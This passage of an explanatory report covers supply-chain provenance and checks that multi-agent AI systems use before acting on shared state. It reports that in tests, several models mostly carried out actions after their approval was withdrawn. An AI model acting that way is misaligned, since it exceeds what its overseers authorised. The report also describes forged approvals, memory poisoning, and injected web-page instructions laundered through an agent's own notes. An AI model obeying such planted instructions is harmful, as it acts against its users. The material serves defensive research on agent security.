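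The evidence on tracing comes mainly from the 2024 Ultralytics attack. Martin-Jones, who works on the Google team that runs a service for displaying attestations, writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that responders could audit the malicious activity because the project used trusted publishing and attestations. But a check for missing attestations would have caught only two of the four malicious versions. The first two came through the project's own workflow, while Santos-Grueiro found that the later two, which the attacker uploaded with an old credential, lacked the usual attestation.

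Several cases besides TanStack support the second lesson. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of one package in August, all with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) describes another such package in September. *OIDC Provenance Didn’t Save TanStack or Red Hat*, a blog post by the vendor getcommit.dev, reports the same problem in 32 Red Hat packages in June, after an attacker took over a GitHub account and started the existing pipeline.

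Santos-Grueiro's census of npm malware gives a rough idea of how often each kind of attack happens. It covers 4,229 malicious versions of existing packages, from advisories published between April 2023 and September 2026. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule from pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, that refuses any release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. The rule would have flagged up to 507 of the malicious versions. Attackers published another 119 through the project's own trusted publisher, which the rule would not have flagged. Of the attacked packages, 82.5% had no earlier evidence to compare.

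So far, provenance seems to expose more attacks than it disguises. The margin is uncertain because Santos-Grueiro had to assume that versions npm had deleted lacked evidence, and because two campaigns account for about 70% of the 507. This could change as more projects adopt trusted publishing and attackers have more reason to attack workflows.

Signed provenance can falsely reassure only those who check it. Installers don't normally require it, so the TanStack packages would probably have spread about as fast without it. The danger is greater for an organisation that checks provenance and then relaxes its other precautions.

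### What a policy can add

SLSA treats provenance as evidence and leaves the reader to set a policy for which evidence is good enough. The simplest policy requires the expected builder, repository and workflow. This catches a package from an unusual pipeline, but it would not have caught the TanStack releases, which came from the usual one.

A policy can also require evidence about the source code. Version 1.2 of the SLSA standard includes attestations that record whether a change met the project's review requirements and who was involved. Requiring these might have stopped the Red Hat attack, in which, according to getcommit.dev, the attacker pushed commits that weren't part of any branch. It would not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the malicious code came from the cache, not the project's source.

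Few organisations can check all this evidence for every package they depend on. An organisation can instead delegate the work to a verifier it trusts, which examines each package's attestations and signs a summary attestation, a single statement of the result. If the pump company did this, it would check one signature per package and rely on the verifier's judgement for the rest.

Standard tools for verifying provenance don't check how a run ended, so a project or registry needs a separate alert for releases from failed runs, such as the TanStack ones. According to SLSA, an attacker with full control of the code inside a trusted builder can still produce provenance that satisfies the policy.

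Stricter rules also block legitimate releases. With pnpm's rule switched on, Santos-Grueiro could not install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures. It was a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for users of an older version. Comparing only releases within the same version line lets the fix through, but it also admits one of the two malicious axios releases. That release followed a genuine one that the maintainers had published by hand. Both came from the same account, and neither had provenance.

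Requiring exactly the same signer every time causes even more false alarms. The certificate includes the branch or tag that the workflow ran on, and many projects create a new tag for each release. An exact comparison raised an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two releases signed through Sigstore. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced this to 13.9%.

pnpm's rule has the opposite weakness, because it looks at what kind of evidence a release has and not at which repository the evidence names. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks with stolen credentials, and the rule flags 17 of them. The attackers could have got 15 of those past it by adding evidence. For 13, provenance from any repository they controlled would have been enough.

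Waiting worked better than checking evidence in this sample. Refusing every release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41, since registries usually removed them within hours. pnpm's rule flags 17, and the wait would have kept out 12 of those too. The best argument for using both is that the rule flags the five releases the wait would have missed.

### Where the trust ends up

Every check depends on a root of trust, a party whose statements the checker accepts without further proof. According to SLSA, users at Level 2 trust each developer, because anyone who can influence the pipeline can compromise the build. At Level 3, they trust the platform instead.

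To reach Level 3 on GitHub, a project has to build with a shared workflow instead of writing its own. This gives attackers fewer places to interfere, but users depend on whoever controls the shared workflow. Verification is also more complicated if that workflow belongs to another repository, because the certificate lists that repository as the signer and the checking program has to find the project's own repository in a separate field.

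SLSA Level 3 doesn't protect against a malicious insider at the build platform. A further set of draft SLSA levels covers the build machine's software image, how the platform started the machine, and the computer it ran on. These levels also need roots of trust. The checker can choose better roots or spread its trust over more parties, but it still has to trust some of them.

Trust in signed provenance depends partly on repository names. Zorz (2026) reported in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that anyone who claimed an abandoned GitHub repository name could publish to the npm packages that still listed it as a trusted publisher. Provenance for such a release would presumably have shown the expected repository name. GitHub, which owns npm, says it has shipped fixes.

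### How many packages have attestations, and who checks them?

The share of packages with attestations depends heavily on which ones are in the count:

| Registry | What the figure covers | Share with attestations |
|---|---|---|
| npm, PyPI, crates.io (Rust) and RubyGems | Newest release of each package, 2026 | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| npm | Popular packages with regular releases, 2026 | 51.4% |
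| npm | Randomly chosen packages with regular releases, 2026 | 25.9% |
| PyPI | All files uploaded in 2025 | 17% |

The first row comes from Solarin and colleagues, who counted whole registries. The two npm rows come from Santos-Grueiro, who included only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. Only 13.7% of the randomly chosen candidates for one sample met that requirement. Attestations are therefore rare among packages in general but fairly common among the most installed ones.

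The last row comes from PyPI (2025), which also reported that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing. In November 2024, shortly after attestations became available, only 20 of PyPI's 360 top packages had them, according to *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. Much of the growth probably happened because projects that publish from GitHub with PyPI's standard tool now produce attestations by default.

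Provenance is not checked by default, however. npm's *Viewing package provenance* explains how to inspect provenance on a package's web page and how to verify it after a download, but both are up to the user. pnpm's rule is off unless somebody enables it. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had enabled it, and 37.1% of them exempted some releases. The count leaves out private projects and other tools, so it doesn't give the share of installations that check provenance. It is still small compared with the more than 23,000 repositories that used the tj-actions action alone.

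Enforcement is weak on NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, as well as on npm. NuGet can add its own signature to a package to show where it came from, but according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), that signature is optional and installers don't enforce it by default.

### Signed AI models

Users also download AI models, often as many large files. A publisher can hash each file, list the hashes in a single in-toto statement and sign it, so anyone who downloads the model can detect a missing or altered file. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025, with support for Sigstore. NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue in March 2025. This early use by one company gives little idea of how many models on public hubs are signed.

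A signed model is like a software package with a publisher's signature but no build provenance. The signature shows that the files are the ones the publisher released, but not which data or code was used to train the model.

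## How can an agent verify shared state before acting on it?

A valid signature shows where an entry came from, but a program still has to decide whether to act on it. In September 2026, Safin and colleagues tested two ways to make that decision in a system of four agents with a shared memory. A supervisor handed out tasks, a researcher looked up documents, a validator reviewed each proposed action, and an executor carried out the approved ones on a test database of 1,000 email records. The team ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each.

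For the main attack, the team replaced the validator with a routine that wrote a forged approval into the shared memory for every task. An executor that simply trusted the approval ran every unsafe action. The team then gave the executor two checks:

- **A signed token.** Each approval had to carry a code computed from the task and a secret key. The code worked for one task and only once.
- **A policy check.** The executor looked up the proposed action, and the records it would touch, in a separate list of what was allowed. This check ignored the approval altogether.

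With both checks in place, no unsafe action ran and every safe one did. The validator was still compromised and still approved everything.

The attacker in these tests held the secret key, so the team also tried each check alone. Using only the token gave the same result as using no check, and using only the policy check gave the same result as using both. The attacker's routine could compute a correct code for any task, and a correct code shows where a task came from, not whether it is allowed. A thief with the pump company's warehouse key could sign "delivered" on every order, but a rule that the warehouse may never change a bank account would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the key.

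Tokens are mainly meant to stop forgers who lack the key, and the experiment included no such forger, so this result doesn't show that tokens are useless. The comparison of the separate checks ran only once, with 60 tasks per condition, and all the agents used the same model, Gemma 4. The reported 100% rate at which the attack bypassed the validator is not a finding about Gemma 4, because the forging routine never called the model.

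The first version of the policy copied the answer key, so it could hardly fail. The team then wrote a second policy without using the answers. It matched the answer key on all 60 tasks, but the same people had written the tasks. Both policies work only when the type of action and the records involved are enough to determine whether the action should go ahead. Neither would stop a payment for pumps that haven't arrived, because the payment program is allowed to pay suppliers either way.

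A second attack put the forged approval in a document that the researcher agent retrieved. This time the validator was a working model. It approved none of the unsafe tasks, but the suspicious text also led it to block 49% of the safe ones. An extra model call that removed claims of earlier approval reduced the share of safe tasks blocked to 7%. The validator then approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, which the policy check stopped. The forged text was blatant, and a subtler forgery might have fooled the validator more often. It would not have affected the policy check, which never read the document.

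### Biba's rule and where an entry came from

The policy check follows a rule that Kenneth Biba set out in a 1977 report for the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation. Biba's model gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level. A program may not read data below its own level or write to data above it, so low-integrity data cannot affect a high-integrity action.

Applied strictly, the rule would forbid the payment program from reading any file that the supplier's agent can edit. The company would be safe from that file but could not use anything in it. A practical system needs conditions under which outside information can affect its actions. One approach is separation of duty, meaning that no single party can complete a sensitive transaction alone. David Clark and David Wilson argued in 1987 that commercial systems need it.

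Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, combines both ideas in a monitor that sits outside the model and controls an agent's long-term memory:

1. When something enters memory, the monitor labels it by the channel it arrived through. Entries from the user or a trusted tool may drive actions. The agent's own notes may inform it. Material from outside may not drive any action.
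2. Whatever derives from outside material gets the same low label. This includes the agent's summary of a web page and the output of a trusted tool that received the page as input.
3. Before a consequential action, the monitor looks at the value that matters, such as the payee. If that value came from outside material, two independent trusted sources must confirm it, or the user must authorise that exact action once.

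The second step deals with a problem Louck calls laundering. Suppose a web page instructs agents to send the customer list to a certain address whenever somebody mentions backups. An agent reads the page while researching another subject and saves the instruction in its own words. Weeks later the user asks about backups, and the agent finds what looks like its own harmless note, which contains little that a filter would flag.

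Louck tested the monitor with eight models, mostly from 2025. Without a defence, 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundered ones succeeded. A defence that judged entries by their content stopped all the direct attacks but left the laundered rate at 68%. Tracing each entry's links to its sources reduced that rate only to 47%, because a summary can lose its link. With the monitor, no attack of either kind succeeded, and every legitimate action that had two confirmations still went through.

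A program checked part of the guarantee by exploring all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory entries and up to two sessions. It found no state in which outside material caused an action without confirmation. A further argument, checked partly by machine and partly by hand, extends this result to memories of any size, but there is no complete formal proof yet.

The zero attack rate follows largely from the monitor's design. The attacks arrived through channels that the monitor labels as untrusted, and it blocks actions based on values from those channels. The tests mainly show that the label survives rewriting, including in Mem0, a memory framework that condenses what it stores. In Mem0, the monitor cut the attack rate from 50% to zero, and the agents completed the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions with and without it.

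The guarantee depends on correct labels and honest confirming sources. In a small test with three models, an attacker who controlled one trusted source never succeeded, but one who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time. The monitor must also identify which stored entry supplied the payee. In some tests it did this by matching text, which a determined attacker could evade.

Enforcing the labels outside the model is an important part of the design, because in the test by Liao and colleagues, a label that only the model could act on left about half of a false statement's effect in place.

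### Memory that records its writer and its readers

Louck's monitor protects one agent's memory. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes MemClaw, a commercial service that many agents write to and read from. Each entry records who wrote it, which agents may read it, whether it is still current, and which entry it replaces. When an agent logs in with its own credential, the service identifies it by that credential and discards any name the agent supplies.

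The researchers tested the live service on three of these points, with mixed results.

In one test, writers created 50 chains of four entries, with each entry linked to the one it came from. The service could trace all 50 chains back to their first entries and identify the correct writer at every step. The writers supplied the links themselves, and did so honestly, so the test shows that the service preserves provenance but not whether it would detect a false link.

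The service did not fully enforce its limits on who may read an entry. An agent that asked for an entry by its identifier could get one belonging to another group, because the service established who was asking but did not check whether that agent was allowed to read the entry. Searches for another group's entries also returned them 44% of the time. The operator repaired the lookup by identifier the next day, and the service then refused all 36 forbidden requests in a new test. Limits on read access have to cover every way of retrieving the data.

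In the third test, when the service accepted two conflicting entries, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases, within about six seconds. But a filter against near-duplicates ran first, and it rejected 206 of 400 entries. "Order 17 was delivered" and "Order 17 was returned" differ by a single word, so the filter could reject the correction and keep the outdated entry. The researchers can't say how many of the 206 were real contradictions, because their test data were also repetitive.

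MemClaw's developers ran these tests themselves, with no other service for comparison, but they published the unflattering results, which are more useful to other builders than the perfect score on provenance. Such tests seem to be unusual. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, found more research on storing and retrieving agents' records than on governing or repairing them, and it calls validation "the missing gate".

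### True when checked, false when used

Suppose the payment program reads "delivered" and sends the money two seconds later, but in between, the warehouse finds the cracked pumps and changes the status to "returned". The payment is wrong even though the program checked the status properly. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, and it has existed in ordinary software for decades. Agents tend to widen the gap because the model needs time to process one result before taking the next step.

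*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of the problem in AI agents, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In 56 of 66 everyday tasks in banking, travel and office work, the agent relied on something it had read earlier still being true. The average gap between the check and the action was 1.77 seconds. Combining the two in a single tool cut the gap to 0.08 seconds, which makes a change in between much less likely but still possible.

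Automatic detection of the gaps worked poorly. A monitor caught 25% of them in reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. With all the defences combined, the share of runs with a gap fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% and 8% probably include only gaps that the monitor recognised, since the researchers had found a gap in 55 of the 66 plans when they read them themselves. There is still little research on the subject. A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on it. The second found the gap across ten open-source browser agents.

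Approvals can go out of date too. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the agent did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after the facts behind it had changed, for example after somebody rewrote the script a user had approved.

An agent can check each fact separately just before acting and still make a mistake, as in one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, adapted here to the pump company. A manager approves an order for 40 pumps. Somebody changes the order to 60, and the manager approves that version too, then withdraws the second approval but not the first. A program that checks whether there is a live approval finds the first one. If it then checks whether an approval matches the current order, it finds the second. Both results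 are correct, but the manager no longer approves buying 60 pumps.

Santos-Grueiro requires one complete justification for each action: an approval that is still valid and covers that exact action on the current version of the record. The service that makes the change must check this justification and make the change in one indivisible step, so that neither the approval nor the record can change in between. If a different service holds the approvals, it can issue a short-lived reservation that the change uses up.

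Five models had the authorisation rule in their prompts, but when an approval disappeared without notice, all five mostly went ahead anyway, even where a status lookup would have revealed the change. When they received a timely notice, the GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models avoided nearly all the unauthorised actions, while the Qwen and Gemma models avoided fewer. The stronger models could follow the rule but rarely checked for themselves whether an approval was still valid.

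In a related test, agents fixed bugs and then tried to publish the fixes to the live system after somebody had revoked permission to do so. A check of the software's version alone let all 12 releases through. The full check stopped all 12, and in 11 cases the agent published to a test site instead, for which it had separate permission. The instructions had named that alternative, so the agent could continue after a refusal.

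### Current facts and outdated plans

Reading the latest entry doesn't help if the agent is following a plan based on an earlier one. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of a planner that stores a plan to ship an order, based on version 3 of the customer's request. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4. Another agent retrieves the newest plan and the newest request, and still ships the order.

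Their system, PlanFence, compares three versions of every input *x* that an action depends on:

- F(*x*), the version from which the planner made the plan
- C(*x*), the version that the acting agent holds
- H(*x*), the version that the input's owner has now

PlanFence allows the action only if F(*x*) = C(*x*) = H(*x*) for every input *x*. In the example, C and H are both 4, so an ordinary freshness check passes, but F is 3. PlanFence can find F because each plan links to the inputs it was based on. When the versions differ, the agent gets the new input and can replan once. If the new plan is also out of date by the time it is ready, PlanFence blocks the action.

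An existing validator caught none of 30 outdated plans that one agent had passed to another, because its log covered only what the receiving agent had read and didn't link the plans to the record versions they were based on. When given those versions, the same validator caught all 30.

Chen and colleagues also ran 30 tasks with five live agents and changed the request once after the planning stage. Agents that checked only for freshness acted on the old plan every time, whereas PlanFence completed all 30 tasks correctly. The comparison put the first group at a disadvantage because it saw the new request only after choosing an action. In a later test, the acting agent saw the new request before choosing and chose correctly in 28 of 30 tasks. But an update has to reach every agent that will act on it, and none of those tasks succeeded, because an auditing agent further along still had the old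 request and changed the correct action to match it.

PlanFence checks with the owners before it acts, which leaves a small gap in which an input can change, as happened in one live run. The indivisible check that Santos-Grueiro proposes would close this gap, but only where the receiving service supports it. All of the live tests used one fairly small model, Qwen3.5-35B.

### Actions that can wait or be reversed

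Databases have long grouped changes into transactions, which take effect as a whole or not at all. Several designs from 2026 apply this approach to agents. In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), a run commits only if it meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back the steps or compensates for them. *Cordon* (2026) keeps an agent's local changes reversible and holds back its effects on the outside world until the whole task passes validation.

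Some actions are harder to undo than others. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The flight is refundable and the hotel charges a cancellation fee, but nobody can recall the email, so the system has to hold it until the other steps are safe. By the same logic, the pump company should make the bank transfer last, after every check that might fail.

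Mraz and colleagues propose that outside services treat an agent's change as tentative and cancel it automatically unless the agent confirms it in time. Services would also declare which of their operations are reversible. This is mostly still a proposal, although code repositories already offer something close to it. In supply chains and scheduling, changes often take effect immediately and cannot be undone. Ding and colleagues call rollback "the rarest capability". Compensating for a change with a refund or cancellation can also fail, because it is a new action that needs its own permissions, according to *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026).

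Some conflicts pass every check on individual entries. In an example from Mraz and colleagues, one agent finds that no code uses a setting and deletes it. At the same moment, another agent sees the setting and writes code that uses it. They edit different files, which merge without errors, but the program is broken. Only a test of the combined result can reveal this, and a transaction lets the system run one before the damage spreads.

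### Reconciliation with somebody else's record

None of these checks catches an accidental mistake by the warehouse agent, such as matching a delivery note to the wrong order. To catch one, the payment program needs a record that the warehouse agent does not control, such as the carrier's receipt or a count by the dock staff. Comparing that record with the warehouse agent's is called reconciliation. In TradeTrap, the broker's statement would have exposed the agent's false holdings after the first purchase.

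An agent also needs to verify its record of its own actions. Suppose the payment program orders a transfer of €18,000 and the connection drops before the bank replies. The program's log shows an error, but the bank may have made the transfer anyway. If the program tries again, the company may pay twice. To avoid this, the program has to ask the bank what happened or attach an identifier to each transfer so that the bank can recognise a repeat. The second method works only if the bank keeps track of those identifiers, since the company's own records can't replace the bank's.

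Reconciling two records prevents a loss only if the second record is available before the agent acts. If someone has altered two digits of a supplier's account number, a monthly bank statement reveals the payment to a stranger only after the money has gone. The program could catch the change before paying by comparing the account number with a separate register of suppliers and asking the bank to confirm the account holder. Louck's monitor accepts this kind of evidence, and Louck gives a company register and a bank as an example of two independent sources. It is unknown how often two such sources exist for routine actions, and Louck leaves the question to future work.

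Records can also disagree for routine reasons, even when nobody has falsified them. If the carrier uploads its receipts every evening, a morning delivery will look false until the receipt arrives. Someone has to decide how long the program should wait for a matching record and who investigates a mismatch.

### Delay, blocked work and upkeep

The published delays are mostly small, though the tests measured different things on different equipment:

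| Check | Added delay | Legitimate work it can stop | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token and policy list (Safin and colleagues) | Not reported | None of the 36 safe tasks in the main attack | Protecting the key; keeping the list of allowed actions current |
| Labels by origin (Louck) | 1.3 microseconds per decision | Actions based on outside information wait for the user unless two trusted sources agree | Deciding which channels and sources to trust |
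| Governed shared memory (Margalit and colleagues) | Typically 1.8 seconds to write an entry; over 19 seconds for the slowest 1% | New entries that resemble old ones | Applying the same access rules on every route |
| Approval check at the moment of action (Santos-Grueiro) | Under 1 millisecond, in an operation of about 50 | Actions whose approval the service can't confirm, for example during an outage | Listing the facts on which each approval depends |
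| Check of a plan's inputs (Chen and colleagues) | 143 to 237 milliseconds per action | Actions whose inputs keep changing | Recording the inputs of every plan |

For comparison, asking a language model to judge whether a stored entry looks malicious took about two seconds in Louck's tests, and it also worked less well. At the setting that let every legitimate action through, the model missed 26% of the laundered attacks. The only setting that stopped all of those attacks also blocked every legitimate action.

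Announcing every change to every agent can keep them current in less time than checking at the moment of action. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, announcements took 52 milliseconds per action when changes were rare and 1,196 when they were frequent, while the time for PlanFence, which checks at the moment of action, hardly changed. Announcements were faster or about equal up to roughly one change per action.

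Verification can hinder agents far more by blocking work than by adding delay. When a plan's inputs changed twice a second and making a new plan took two seconds, PlanFence correctly blocked all 30 test actions, because each plan was out of date before it was ready. Louck's monitor blocks more work when outside information has no way to gain trust. Removing the option to trust information confirmed by two sources reduced the share of tasks that agents completed from 96% to 77%, with no gain in security.

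Louck suggests matching the check to the stakes, with two confirming sources for routine, reversible actions, at least three for large payments or changes of permissions, and the user's own authorisation for the most serious actions. The pump company can easily tolerate the delay, because its payment program reads the order file only every ten minutes. Upkeep is harder, because the company has to write down who may settle a delivery and remember to revise the rule on the day it gives the supplier's agent access to the file.

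## When does checking several sources help?

Louck's monitor lets an agent act on outside information once two independent trusted sources confirm it, and Louck suggests at least three for large payments. The number of sources needed depends on how many can be wrong at once. Around 1980, computer scientists worked out how many participants are needed when a fixed number are faulty. That fixed number is much harder to determine for price feeds and language models, which often fail together.

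### Three participants and one liar

Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that two working processors cannot always outvote a faulty third if it can give them inconsistent information. Engineers had previously assumed that they could. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease retold the result as a story about generals who must agree on a battle plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. Engineers now call a participant Byzantine if it may do anything, including giving different false information to different participants.

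Suppose the pump company's warehouse agent sends the status of an order to two readers, the payment program and a stock program that tracks available pumps. The company wants to guarantee that honest readers always act on the same status, and that they act on the status the warehouse agent sent if that agent is honest. To catch a lie, each reader sends the other the status it received.

The payment program receives "delivered" from the warehouse agent, but the stock program reports having received "returned". There are two possible explanations:

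- The stock program is lying. The warehouse agent is honest, so the payment program must act on "delivered".
- The warehouse agent is lying and sent the two readers different statuses.

The payment program receives the same messages in both cases, so it must act on "delivered" in both. By the same reasoning, the stock program must act on the "returned" message it received in the second case. The two honest programs then disagree about the order. No rule can fix this, because any rule gives the same result for the same messages.

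A fourth participant, say an accounting program, solves the problem. The warehouse agent sends the status to all three readers, each reader passes on what it received, and each acts on the majority of its three values. If the accounting program lies, the payment program still has "delivered" from the warehouse agent and "delivered" from the stock program. If the warehouse agent lies, all three readers are honest, so they end up with the same three values and choose the same status. (If there is no majority, they use a default that they agreed on beforehand.)

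A group needs at least 3*f* + 1 participants to cope with *f* faulty ones, so it needs four to cope with one liar and seven to cope with two. Lamport and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If six participants could cope with two liars, then three computers, each simulating two of the six, could cope with one liar, which is impossible. The same limit applies if the participants only need to agree approximately, for example on a time of attack to within ten minutes.

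The result assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can tell when a message is missing. Detecting a missing message requires a time limit and reasonably synchronised clocks. The basic method also needs a direct connection between every pair of participants, and a broken connection counts as a fault.

Signatures make the problem easier because the stock program could no longer forge a "returned" status from the warehouse agent. If the warehouse agent signed two conflicting statuses, they would expose it, much as conflicting checkpoints expose a dishonest log to its witnesses. According to Pease and colleagues, 2*f* + 1 participants are then enough to tolerate *f* faulty ones, so three can tolerate one.

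Reaching agreement takes a lot of communication. With the original unsigned method, four participants, one of them a liar, need two rounds and nine messages to agree on one value. Seven participants, two of them liars, need three rounds and 156 messages, although they can combine many of these. The agreed value can still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device can supply a meaningless value, which all the processors will then use. For important inputs, they recommend several separate devices, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system.

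### The median of seven price feeds

A lending program that reads several price feeds has an easier problem, because only one program has to decide. More than half of the feeds must be accurate, so the program needs 2*f* + 1 feeds to tolerate *f* false ones. With seven feeds, it can tolerate three false ones.

Suppose a token trades at about $10. Four honest feeds report $9.98, $10.00, $10.01 and $10.02, and three false ones report $100. The median is the fourth of the seven prices in order, which is $10.02. If the false feeds report $1 instead, the median is $9.98. Whatever the three report, they can't push the median outside the range of the honest prices. They can push the average outside that range, and three reports of $100 would raise it to $48.57.

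With a fourth false feed, the median becomes $100 and no longer protects the program. The median can also fail with only three false feeds if one honest feed misses the time limit, because half of the remaining six prices are then false. The program therefore has to wait for the slowest honest feed, and a feed that sends nothing can make it wait until the time limit. The KelpDAO attackers exploited a similar weakness. They overloaded the verifier's outside source, and the verifier then relied on the two servers they had compromised.

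A median would have helped in the dispute over USDe, which fell to $0.65 on Binance while trading at $0.99 on two other platforms, because the median of those three prices is $0.99. Programs that must use the same price also have to agree on it, unless they all read it from one ledger.

### A 30-minute average

Another approach is to compare a source with its own recent past. Suppose a lending program uses the average price over the last 30 minutes, and somebody pushes a $10 token to $100 for 12 seconds. The average is

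(1,788 seconds × $10 + 12 seconds × $100) ÷ 1,800 seconds = $10.60

so a price that is ten times too high raises the average by only 6%. More generally, if the price is *k* times too high for *d* seconds out of *T*, the average rises by a fraction (*k* − 1) × *d* ÷ *T*.

An attacker can still manipulate the average. By the same formula, holding the price at $100 for five minutes raises the average to $25, and so does holding it at $2,260 for 12 seconds. Either would be very expensive in a busy market, because other traders would sell at the inflated price, but an attacker might be able to afford it in a thin market like the one for Mango's token.

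The average also responds slowly to genuine changes. In the earlier loan example, a borrower owed $700 against 1,000 tokens worth $1 each, and liquidation began below $0.875. If the price drops to $0.80 and stays there, a program using the current price can liquidate at once, while the collateral is still worth $800. The 30-minute average takes nearly 19 minutes to fall to $0.875. If the price slips below $0.70 in the meantime, the collateral no longer covers the debt.

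Taking the median of several price feeds adds less delay than averaging prices over time, but it can't help if the market price itself is wrong, because accurate feeds will report that wrong price. Averaging over time helps against a short disturbance in the market, but the average is out of date whenever the price really moves. A program that uses both will still accept a false price if it lasts long enough and reaches most of the feeds.

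### Rebuilding software to check it

Software can be checked against a second build, much as a price can be checked against a second feed. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can create a bit-for-bit identical copy. A rebuilder is an independent party that does this and compares its copy with the published one. The comparison doesn't require a median, because the two copies either match or they don't.

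Comparing a package with an independent rebuild can catch tampering that signed provenance misses. According to SLSA, a poisoned cache like TanStack's doesn't affect a rebuilder that uses its own isolated machines, so the rebuilt package would differ from the malicious one. A clean rebuild would presumably also have exposed the malicious SolarWinds update, because the altered source file was never in the developers' repository.

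The main obstacle is that honest builds often differ too, usually because a package records the time or the folder in which somebody built it. Developers have removed many of these differences:

| Software | Share that rebuilders could reproduce exactly |
|---|---|
| Debian, next release ("forky"), May 2026 | 98.3% of packages that run on any type of processor; 97.2% of those for ordinary PCs |
| Debian, stable release ("trixie"), May 2026 | 91.7% and 95.6% |
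| Nix packages, 2024 | Up to 93% |
| IzzyOnDroid, a collection of Android apps, June 2026 | 66.7% |

*Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) is the source of the figures for Debian, a free operating system. The other two come from the June 2026 report of Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice. In May, Debian's release team announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that new packages must be reproducible to enter the next release and that existing ones must not become less reproducible. The team can still grant exceptions.

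Users can also require rebuilds before they install anything. Reproducible Builds describes a demonstration in which a Debian computer requests signed confirmation of each package from two independent rebuilders. The installation fails if any package it depends on is not reproducible. That could be inconvenient even though most packages are now reproducible. On an example system shown by Levsen, 60 of 2,268 packages were not. A mismatch in one of those 60 is weak evidence of tampering, but a mismatch in a package that has always matched deserves an investigation.

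Debian has only five or six rebuilders, and Fedora, another free operating system, has one. Levsen, who works on Debian's rebuilding service, asks "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" in a call for more volunteers.

More rebuilders won't help if they all use the same compromised inputs. Rebuilding malicious source code produces the same malicious program. In a paper summarised by Reproducible Builds, Muto and Suzaki add that a rebuild can reproduce a compromised build without detecting it. This could happen, for example, if every rebuilder downloads the same infected compiler.

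### Several feeds, one market

The median of seven price feeds can tolerate three false ones. But if five of the seven take their price from the same exchange, anyone who pushes up the price there, as Eisenberg did with Mango's token, makes all five wrong at once. The median is then wrong too, even though none of the five feeds has malfunctioned. The program receives seven reports, but they come from only three origins, meaning places where the price was first observed.

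The 3*f* + 1 bound has the same limitation. It gives the number of participants a system needs for a given *f*, but not how large *f* might be. If one event can make five participants fail, a system that uses unsigned messages needs at least 16 participants to survive it.

AI agents may read the same news story or take notes from the same memory, and running them on different models doesn't change the facts they start from. They may also run the same model. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three observers running copies of one model judged the same teammate. Depending on the model, all three were wrong together 3.5 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Mixing models removed the part of the problem caused by sharing a model, but some cases were hard for all of them.

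### Different models, same mistakes

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly by their answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

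Later studies found similar overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies and found an average error correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the errors move together perfectly. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. One of the three models was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the result may not describe current models.

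The best evidence on newer models comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For two judges that are each wrong with probability *p*, and whose errors have correlation *ρ*,

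probability that both are wrong = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong in 4.8% of cases, more than seven times as often.

A related formula converts *n* judges into an effective number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

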